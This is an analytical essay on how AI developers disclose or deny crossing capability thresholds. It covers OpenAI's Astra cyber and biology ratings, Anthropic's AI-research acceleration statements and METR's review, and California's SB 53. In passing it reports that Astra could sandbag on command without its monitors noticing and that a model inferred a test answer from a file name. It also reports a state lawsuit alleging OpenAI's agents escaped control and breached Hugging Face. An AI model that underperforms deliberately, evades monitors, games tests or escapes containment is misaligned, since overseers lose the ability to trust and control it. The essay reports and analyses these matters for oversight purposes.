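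OpenAI's experts then set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and common tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox, though the experts later realised this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. Within 12 hours it had also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

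Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its attacks worked against browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The first part of OpenAI's definition requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's own experts had tried two products, and the outside tester had seen no success against the best-defended targets. OpenAI could have used these results to make a reasonable case against declaring the threshold crossed. It didn't, which is fairly good evidence that it was not trying hard to avoid the rating. A cynic could reply that OpenAI wanted the rating, but how plausible that is depends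 on the commercial value of a declaration.

### What developers deny

In Astra's system card, OpenAI also concluded that the model was not Critical for biology, partly based on tests with "indicative" pass marks that it set after consulting outside experts. One test asks the model to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, and lower scores are better. The pass mark was 9.40. Astra missed it with 13.13, as did a version trained not to refuse requests, with 12.58. An older test asks the model to identify which of five designed proteins will bind to a target. The pass mark was 30% and Astra scored zero, although GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%.

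That zero is hard to interpret. A stronger model that scores below its predecessor may have approached the task differently rather than known less, and OpenAI has retired the test for other reasons. Some versions of the model worked out from the name of a file setting, "single_true", that only one protein was correct. OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on purpose when told to, without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this unprompted, but the finding makes a low score weaker support for a denial.

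SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra separately. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on a test of practical virology knowledge, but did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad biology test. On this evidence, the denial seems plausible but not firmly established. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of the next system card, Mowshowitz likewise doubts that the November models deserve a Critical rating for biology, but is "not so confident that they don't."

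On AI self-improvement, OpenAI moved from denial to declaration in about four months.

| Developer | Statement about automated AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | None of the three GPT-5.6 models is High |
| OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | Astra scores below the indicative mark for High on a test of fixing research bugs |
| OpenAI, 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra is High; GPT-6.2 Sol is not |
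| Anthropic, 9–10 November 2026 | Denial for Claude Mythos 5.2, then a declaration for the company as a whole |
| Google DeepMind, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro has not reached the company's threshold |
| Meta, 2025 framework | No threshold for this risk |
| xAI, 2025 framework | Limits on how models behave, not on their research ability |

The September test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 78% of them. OpenAI's denial was correct by the company's own standard and held for 75 days, until the next version of the model met the High threshold. When models are improving this quickly, a denial will probably go out of date within months. Google DeepMind's denial is more than a year old and covers only Gemini 3 Pro.

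Because those frameworks have no comparable threshold, we can infer nothing from Meta's and xAI's silence on this risk. xAI has also been late with the documents it does publish. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish the model card until August.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no public safety frameworks in 2025, let anyone download the weights of many of their models. Outsiders can test those models for dangerous capabilities, even first training them not to refuse requests, so they depend much less on what the developer says. They depend more on the developer when a model is closed, even if the firm publishes little.

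### Models the public hasn't used

OpenAI's August announcement is unusual because it concerned a model that nobody outside the company could yet buy. OpenAI has said less about its other unreleased models. The November system card describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "the first model we are deploying externally" that is High for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether OpenAI already had an internal model at that level. In August, it had held back large training runs for "future versions of Astra", so stronger models were on the way.

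The omission matters more for self-improvement than for the other risks. A model that can help a novice build a weapon becomes dangerous to the public mainly when novices can use it, and the developer has to publish its assessment at about that time. A model that speeds up AI research is used mostly inside the company that built it. If the public first learns on release day that the model crossed the threshold, it may already have been speeding up research for weeks or months.

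Governments may learn what a model can do before the public does. OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it and, at the government's request, began with a preview for a small group of partners. A developer that is publicly silent may therefore have told officials a good deal.

Some released products also go unassessed. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a version OpenAI sold at the same time. OpenAI has been candid about thresholds, but not about every kind of bad news. According to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly commentary on AI, the company decided not to disclose a "Wiki Incident" that came before its model's breach of Hugging Face. An incident is different from a threshold crossing, but the company decides whether to disclose either one.

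### Evidence, safeguards or the release date?

Most of the declarations in the table came on release day. The tests must have finished earlier, because developers had to choose and build safeguards in response to the results. If firms had declared each crossing as soon as they had the evidence, the declarations would be scattered through the months before release. For these models, when the public heard seems to have depended on the release date.

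Release-day declarations are weak evidence for the idea, which Verrecchia's model would suggest, that firms wait to declare a threshold crossed until their safeguards are ready. If a framework requires safeguards before release, they will be ready on release day whether or not the firm delayed its declaration for them.

OpenAI said when it reached its conclusion about Astra, which helps to test whether firms speak when evidence arrives or wait for safeguards. It made its August announcement the next day, while some internal work on the model still fell short of the new security requirements. That timing supports the first explanation over the second. The full declaration fits the second better, because it came four days after OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run, and in the same post OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

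OpenAI had also given early warning twice before, though less formally. In June 2025 it described how it was preparing for High biological capability, about a month before it released ChatGPT agent. On 23 January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would reach the High level for cyberattack "soon", according to CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex 13 days later. OpenAI therefore tends to warn the public about a new level two to four weeks before releasing the model, so the absence of such a warning deserves some weight in interpreting its silence, at least for a level it has not reached before.

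### Do declarations set off other declarations?

A firm might also declare a threshold crossed because a rival has just done so. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, explain how one piece of news can prompt others. They start from Dye's assumption that investors don't know whether a firm has anything to disclose, and let the firm choose when to disclose. At some point, outside news arrives that bears on the firm's value. The firm can gain by waiting, because it can always disclose later but can't take back a disclosure.

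Suppose buyers value a silent developer at 0.33 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, and one developer can prove its quality is 0.35. Next month's outside news is equally likely to raise the value of silent developers to 0.43 or lower it to 0.23. If the developer discloses now, it gets 0.35. If it waits, it can stay silent after good news and get 0.43, or prove its quality after bad news and still get 0.35. Waiting is worth 0.39 on average, which is 0.04 more than disclosing now, so the developer stays silent unless a month at the slightly lower price costs it more than that gain.

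Bad outside news prompts all the developers in this position to disclose at once, so their announcements cluster, while good news keeps them quiet. This asymmetry arises only if developers could have disclosed before the news. Those with excellent results will already have published them, which leaves mostly mediocre and poor results to come out afterwards. If no developer had been able to disclose earlier, the excellent results would also be unpublished, and good news would prompt disclosures too.

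When a developer declares that its models have crossed a biological weapons threshold, it hurts silent rivals with models of similar strength, because regulators will suspect that they have crossed it too. Rivals gain by speaking only if they can report that their models are less dangerous than regulators fear. The theory therefore predicts a burst of denials, or of graded statements such as "High but not Critical". Under the theory, a developer that knows it has crossed the threshold has no new reason to admit it.

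The biological statements of 2025 came close together. OpenAI made its declaration 56 days after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind issued its alert 15 days after that. The alert fits the theory well, since Google DeepMind said Deep Think was close to the threshold without conceding that it had crossed. OpenAI's declaration fits less well, because OpenAI accepted the more worrying category without definite evidence that its model belonged there. Going second may have been easier, after Anthropic had made its declaration and released its model on the same day. The simplest explanation is that the three companies had models of similar ability at about the same time.

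OpenAI's declaration about AI self-improvement came a week after Anthropic amended its prospectus, which looks more like a reaction. The timing could also be chance, because OpenAI's main releases of 9 July, 3 September and 17 November were about 65 days apart on average, so one would fall in the week after any given date about one time in nine. OpenAI also can't have done all the testing behind a system card in seven days, although it could have changed the wording.

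Cyberattack declarations don't support the idea that rivals influence each other's timing, because OpenAI had no rival's declaration to follow. Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, but it had no cyberattack threshold to declare crossed. With so few cases, we can't rule out that rivals influence each other, but release schedules and similar rates of progress would produce most of this pattern on their own.

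### Does it pay to declare?

A developer that declares its model dangerous is also claiming that it is powerful. When Altman gave his warning in January, he also promised "exciting launches" for Codex, OpenAI's programming product. OpenAI launched Astra two days after rating it Critical, with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. OpenAI also said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

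A rating can be more convincing than a boast because it brings duties. A firm with a mediocre model would gain little by rating it Critical, since it would then have to monitor the model, restrict it and delay its release. On this view, these duties make the rating believable as an advertisement, and OpenAI's willingness to accept them gave customers evidence of its model's capability that a benchmark score could not.

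But OpenAI could have gotten most of the publicity without the rating. It published Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench anyway, and customers who care about cybersecurity can understand the browser attack without knowing its Preparedness Framework level. The extra publicity from the declaration was probably small compared with the training delays and the computing power that OpenAI now uses to monitor customers' use of Astra with tools.

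The safeguards also keep most customers from using the ability that led to the rating. On a set of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known kind of flaw, Astra completes 2.4% for ordinary users and 92% for members of Daybreak Blue, a program for approved defenders. OpenAI can therefore sell the full ability only to a restricted group, while other customers face more interruptions.

The rating also brought no obvious price premium. The programmer and blogger Willison noted that OpenAI would charge the same for Astra as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, at $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $50 per million written. Prices alone can't show whether Astra would have sold for less, or to fewer people, without the reputation that the rating gave it.

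OpenAI says that declaring a threshold crossed hurt its business, at least in the short run, because pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It had a reason to stress this disadvantage, since it was arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals. But it did pause, and its main competitors did not have to.

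Publicity doesn't explain the biological declarations well, because that ability has no market like the one for cyberattack ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both declared as a precaution when they could have said that the evidence was inconclusive. Concern about the risk, or about being caught out later, explains those decisions better. For cyberattack, publicity probably offset part, but not all, of the burden of declaring. A developer that hides a cyberattack crossing gives up some of that publicity, so its silence about cyberattack should be slightly better evidence that it has nothing to declare than its silence about biology.

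## What lay behind Anthropic's statements that its AI research threshold had not been met?

Outsiders seldom learn what a developer knew when it denied having crossed a threshold. They later learned some of what Anthropic knew about its AI research threshold, because the company let METR read the private version of a risk report and METR compared it with the public one. Anthropic denied having crossed the threshold in February, August and early November 2026. The day after the last denial, it declared that it had crossed it.

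| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told the public | What outsiders learned then or later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross the threshold, though this is getting harder to rule out | The denial rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, five of whom at first gave less reassuring answers |
| 14 August | AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 | In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2 |
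| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards | METR was finishing an assessment that put the pace at about double |
| 2 November | That has already happened once, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold | METR published its assessment three days later |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain | |
| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models | The forecasts behind this remain private |

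### How the wording changed

The February denial and the November declaration concern different tests. The denial, for Opus 4.6, was about automating an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that test in version 3.0 of its policy and kept only a test of faster progress, which it had first worded as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

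On 2 April the company added that it meant a doubling in how fast AI capabilities improve overall, not in researchers' productivity. By July, version 3.4 had replaced the years 2018–2024 with the two current baselines, both of which describe progress without significant help from AI.

The April change looks like the clarification Anthropic said it was, because the February wording already referred to AI progress. But the timing was sensitive, because that month Anthropic said it took seriously a figure suggesting that Claude Mythos Preview made its employees about four times as productive. If the threshold had meant productivity, that figure would have put the company well past it. There were good reasons to distrust the figure, though. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, called it very unlikely that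 AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

### A survey of sixteen people

By February, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research were so easy that they could not distinguish between strong models, so the company relied mainly on a staff survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, in which the key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

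An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have had to tick the same box as one who thought it was zero. Sixteen such answers would therefore be consistent with a substantial risk, yet Anthropic used them to support a claim that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 employees didn't tick that box at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

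Following up only the alarming answers is a problem even without any pressure, because it gives people a chance to change their minds in only one direction. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. It also criticised the survey's framing. Employees could see from the title that the survey was about the company's next safety level, and the table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

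METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion anyway. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that people had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. The denial was therefore probably correct, but Anthropic's evidence alone gave readers little reason to believe it.

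A further objection, which turned out to matter more, concerned Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously while humans still chose the direction, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results. It recommended tracking early indicators, such as the efficiency of algorithms. The new threshold concerned this kind of acceleration, which the February evidence hardly addressed.

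### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic disclosed that its research was speeding up. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Outside testing was less useful for measuring the speedup. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, and that it was roughly the advance expected from the existing trend.

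The August risk report assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including one unavailable to the public that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as apparently more powerful than Mythos. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company also reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its early indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up during 2025, but believed AI was a key factor in the faster trend since.

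The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the report's figures that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

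"Less than two" and 1.97 are consistent, but they should leave a reader with very different beliefs. Suppose the true factor was equally likely to be anywhere within 0.4 of the estimate. An estimate of 1.5 would then rule out a doubling. An estimate of 1.97 would leave a 46% chance of one, or somewhat less if the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, as Anthropic believed. Readers of the public version could not tell which case applied.

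The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects. A company that estimates its acceleration at just under a factor of 2, and whose models are taking over more of its research, has reason to expect that it will soon reach 2. Anthropic believed the estimate was too high, which weakens that reason but doesn't remove it. Its public sentence about a factor of 2 covered only what it had measured and omitted what it expected, which was the part of the test that later decided whether the threshold had been met.

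### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's records. The records included data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and how employees used AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

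The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Some of the models were not public, and these were dated by the day most employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

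| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Acceleration in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Acceleration when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using private evidence as well | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI by October 2026 | Perhaps 80% |

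The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, in which case Anthropic has accelerated less than it seems, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster.

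METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It was much less sure about the 80% figure. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

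Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold could depend on how much of the acceleration comes from AI, and on how one reads the threshold. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives 1.6, well short of double the pace without AI. But the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a "substantial part" of the doubling, which suggests that other factors may supply the rest. On that looser reading, 1.9 is very close to the required doubling.

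Readers can't settle the question from the evidence METR published. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

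METR's judgement deserves considerable but not unlimited trust here. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic controlled what METR could examine, and halfway through the process it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

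### Had Anthropic already crossed the line?

On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra compared METR's public findings with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026). In her view, progress was about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the private report.

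Cotra also estimated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress. In the earlier example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three times their normal pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if it matters as much as their labour, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

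In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the roughly tenfold speed-up that the calculation links to a doubling of progress. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and staff have misjudged this kind of thing before. Anyone who doubts that researchers are working ten times faster also has reason to doubt that AI has doubled progress. Redwood Research doubted a much smaller speed-up in April.

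METR's reviewers were more cautious than Cotra, but they were judging the models of 15 July, while Cotra was writing about the autumn. METR called it plausible that the July models had met the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Cotra and the reviewers could both be right if Anthropic met the threshold between July and October.

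Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded for the company. Brinsa quotes him as writing that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

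This is a reasonable defence of redacting how Anthropic trains its models. It is weaker for the August report's sentence about exceeding a factor of 2, which contains no method a rival could copy. A rival who learned that the factor was 1.97 instead of "less than 2" would gain very little.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic made its declaration while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the sale could be the largest of its kind ever. Zinner compared the three versions of the prospectus and found that Anthropic, besides adding the determination on 10 November, had removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that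 further reports would follow.

Anthropic went from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days. The pace of research could not have changed much in that time, so the company probably either finished an analysis or changed its mind about how to apply the definition. METR's reports, which came out in between, may have pushed it to decide. Legal advice about what a company must tell investors may also have prompted the change.

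Anthropic's denial on 9 November covered only Claude Mythos 5.2. The company judged that the model wasn't close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and promised to publish more soon about acceleration across the company. But its position on company-wide acceleration was about to change, and the people who wrote the system card may well have known that.

If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, at least 118 days passed before it said so. About 30 of these came before the August report, a delay the policy allows, and the other 88 came after it. At double the normal pace, 118 days would bring nearly eight months of normal progress. If Anthropic crossed the threshold in mid-October, the delay was less than four weeks. If it met the threshold only when it formed a new expectation about future models, there may have been almost no delay.

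The public also can't check the declaration itself. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its forecasts for future models are among the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment. For the August denial, by contrast, outsiders eventually got a number they could dispute.

### Concealment, honest doubt or favourable rounding?

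Anthropic probably did not hide a crossing it knew about, since it gave METR the private report and let METR publish the 1.97 figure, which it could have redacted. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry to slow down and named AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month put the acceleration at 1.5 or more.

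Anthropic would also have gained fairly little by hiding that it had met the threshold. The firmest requirement at this threshold is to let an outside reviewer read a nearly complete risk report, and Anthropic had already done this with METR. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report, but thezvi points out that it had not. The share sale gave the company a reason to avoid alarming regulators, but some investors would have welcomed news that the threshold had been met.

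Honest doubt explains much more about the statements. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and staff disagreed about how much credit AI deserved. METR's researchers, who had no shares to sell, also thought in July that the threshold had probably not been crossed. There is no evidence that Anthropic knew of a crossing before November, if knowing requires, as defined earlier, that the people with authority had concluded that one occurred.

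But doubt doesn't explain why the public version of the August report was more reassuring than the private one. If the company was unsure whether it had exceeded 2, it could have said so in both. The people who approved the report knew about the doubt, even if they didn't know of any threshold being crossed. Most readers never learned how serious that doubt was.

The best explanation is probably that Anthropic was genuinely unsure and resolved the doubt in its own favour. It did the same with the February survey, when it treated "less than 50%" as "very unlikely", counted a missing answer as a no and questioned only the employees whose answers were alarming. None of these choices was outrageous, and the people making them may not have noticed a pattern. A developer just below a threshold, like a company that reports a very small profit, has many small judgements to make and a reason to prefer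 one answer.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. METR was looking for weaknesses in a reassuring argument, so it was more likely to notice mistakes that made the argument stronger than mistakes that made it weaker. Anthropic also made some judgements that went against its interests. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and in November it declared that a threshold had been crossed based on a forecast, when it could have waited for the measurements. The August wording may simply have been careless.

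A single case can't show how often developers present uncertain results in their own favour. This case is also unusual, because Anthropic publishes more than most developers about this risk and let outsiders see the difference between its two versions. A less open developer could have left out the same sentence without anyone finding out. So it is risky to assume that the gap is smaller at other companies, though it could be, especially for thresholds with clearer test results.

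The case shows that a denial can be true and still leave out a lot. "Below 2" is compatible with an estimate of 1.97, so outsiders should ask the developer for its central estimate, its range and what it expects over the next few months. If a developer has these numbers but publishes only whether the threshold has been met, outsiders should give its denial considerably less weight.

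## Do laws and outside reviewers make silence more informative?

Outsiders know that Anthropic's private estimate was less reassuring than its public one only because the company agreed to let METR compare them. Silence would be better evidence that no model had crossed a threshold if firms faced a heavy penalty for hiding a crossing or couldn't turn reviewers away.

### How a penalty can make silence reassuring

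*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a firm whose value starts high but may collapse at any time. Only the manager sees the collapse. Outsiders may discover it later, and if the firm had kept quiet, it can then expect to pay a penalty. Proving good news costs money, while admitting bad news costs nothing beyond the fall in the firm's price.

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year while outsiders are sure its models are below a threshold, nothing once they know that one has crossed it, and a proportionate amount in between. Crossings occur at a rate of 0.3 a year. Outsiders discover a hidden crossing after two years on average, and the developer then pays $160 million, so hiding costs it an expected $80 million a year. At first the developer hides a crossing, because it earns more than that by staying silent. But the longer it stays silent, the more outsiders suspect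 a crossing. After about 11 months, they put the chance that its models are still below the threshold at 80%. The developer then earns $80 million a year by staying silent, which only equals the expected cost, so it no longer gains by hiding a crossing.

From then on, some developers that have crossed the threshold declare it and others don't. If they all declared it, outsiders would fully trust any developer that was still silent, and developers would again benefit from hiding a crossing. In the model, just enough of them declare it to hold outsiders' estimate at 80%. Silence is good news only in that it stops the estimate from getting worse.

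| Penalty if outsiders discover a hidden crossing | Expected cost of hiding, per year | Chance that a long-silent developer has crossed |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million or less | $40 million or less | 60% |
| $120 million | $60 million | 40% |
| $160 million | $80 million | 20% |
| $200 million or more | $100 million or more | 0% |

Penalties of up to $80 million have no effect here, because outsiders' trust never falls far enough to make declaring attractive. The table also assumes that developers know when they have crossed a threshold, and that proving safety costs too much to be worthwhile. With a large enough penalty, firms in the model stop proving good news anyway, because outsiders take silence as good news and staying silent is free. AI developers could therefore publish fewer test results.

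Dye (2017) shows in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* that if a seller has to compensate buyers for hiding bad news, raising the damages or the chance of detection can make the seller disclose less. This is because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller is silent. Suppose they pay $100 million for such an asset, and the seller knows it is worth $60 million. Buyers find out a quarter of the time, and the seller then pays them twice the $40 million they overpaid. The expected damages are $20 million, so the seller still gains $20 million by hiding the news. If the damages rise to three times the overpayment, buyers will pay more for the asset, and sellers with slightly better news will also start to hide it.

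The result depends on weak enforcement. In an earlier version, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), Dye notes that the seller would instead reveal bad news and withhold good news once the chance of detection multiplied by the damages multiplier exceeds 1. In the example, this would require damages of more than four times the overpayment.

Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023) call the two forces deterrence and insurance. In their model, lower litigation risk leads firms to disclose less of their very bad news but more of their mildly bad news. A fine paid to the state deters without insuring anyone, so Dye's result is a weaker objection to fines than to damages. But fines can discourage testing. Dahm, González and Porteiro find that stricter enforcement reduces both selective reporting and firms' search for information.

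### California's law and its first disputes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's published framework legally binding. Its main provisions cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, the attorney general can sue for a penalty if a developer doesn't publish a required document, doesn't report a serious incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework.

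So the law punishes some silence, such as a large developer's failure to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new model. But the law doesn't require developers to say whether a model has crossed each capability threshold. Its list of catastrophic risks covers weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and other serious crimes, and loss of control, but doesn't name automated AI research.

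For models in internal use, the developer sends its summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office keeps them confidential, and the public can't obtain them through records requests. A developer could therefore tell the state, but not the public, that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold without breaking any rule.

The law also exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that denies a crossing it knows about still takes a legal risk, which makes denials somewhat better evidence that no crossing occurred. It is unclear whether a true but reassuring statement, like Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2", would count as "misleading".

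The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, reduced from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. For any developer large enough to face it, one fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. In the earlier example, a developer would have to commit more than 80 violations before the fines gave it any reason to declare. The publicity or other lawsuits that followed could easily hurt it more than the fines.

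The first public dispute under the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High for cyberattack in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that a High rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

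OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the allegation remains unproven.

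In this dispute, The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of missing the safeguards for a High rating only because OpenAI had declared the model High. If OpenAI had said the model was below the threshold, critics would have had to show that the rating itself was wrong, which is much harder. Making frameworks enforceable therefore makes it legally riskier for developers to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. It also rewards vague wording, since an ambiguous rule is easier to break in good faith.

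In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, this one more directly about silence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. Anyone can check whether a promised document has been published, so a promise to publish makes later silence easier to notice.

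California sued OpenAI in November over its models' breach of Hugging Face. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were strictly controlled while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. This case, too, is about what a company said as well as what it did. In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

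### New York, Europe and share offerings

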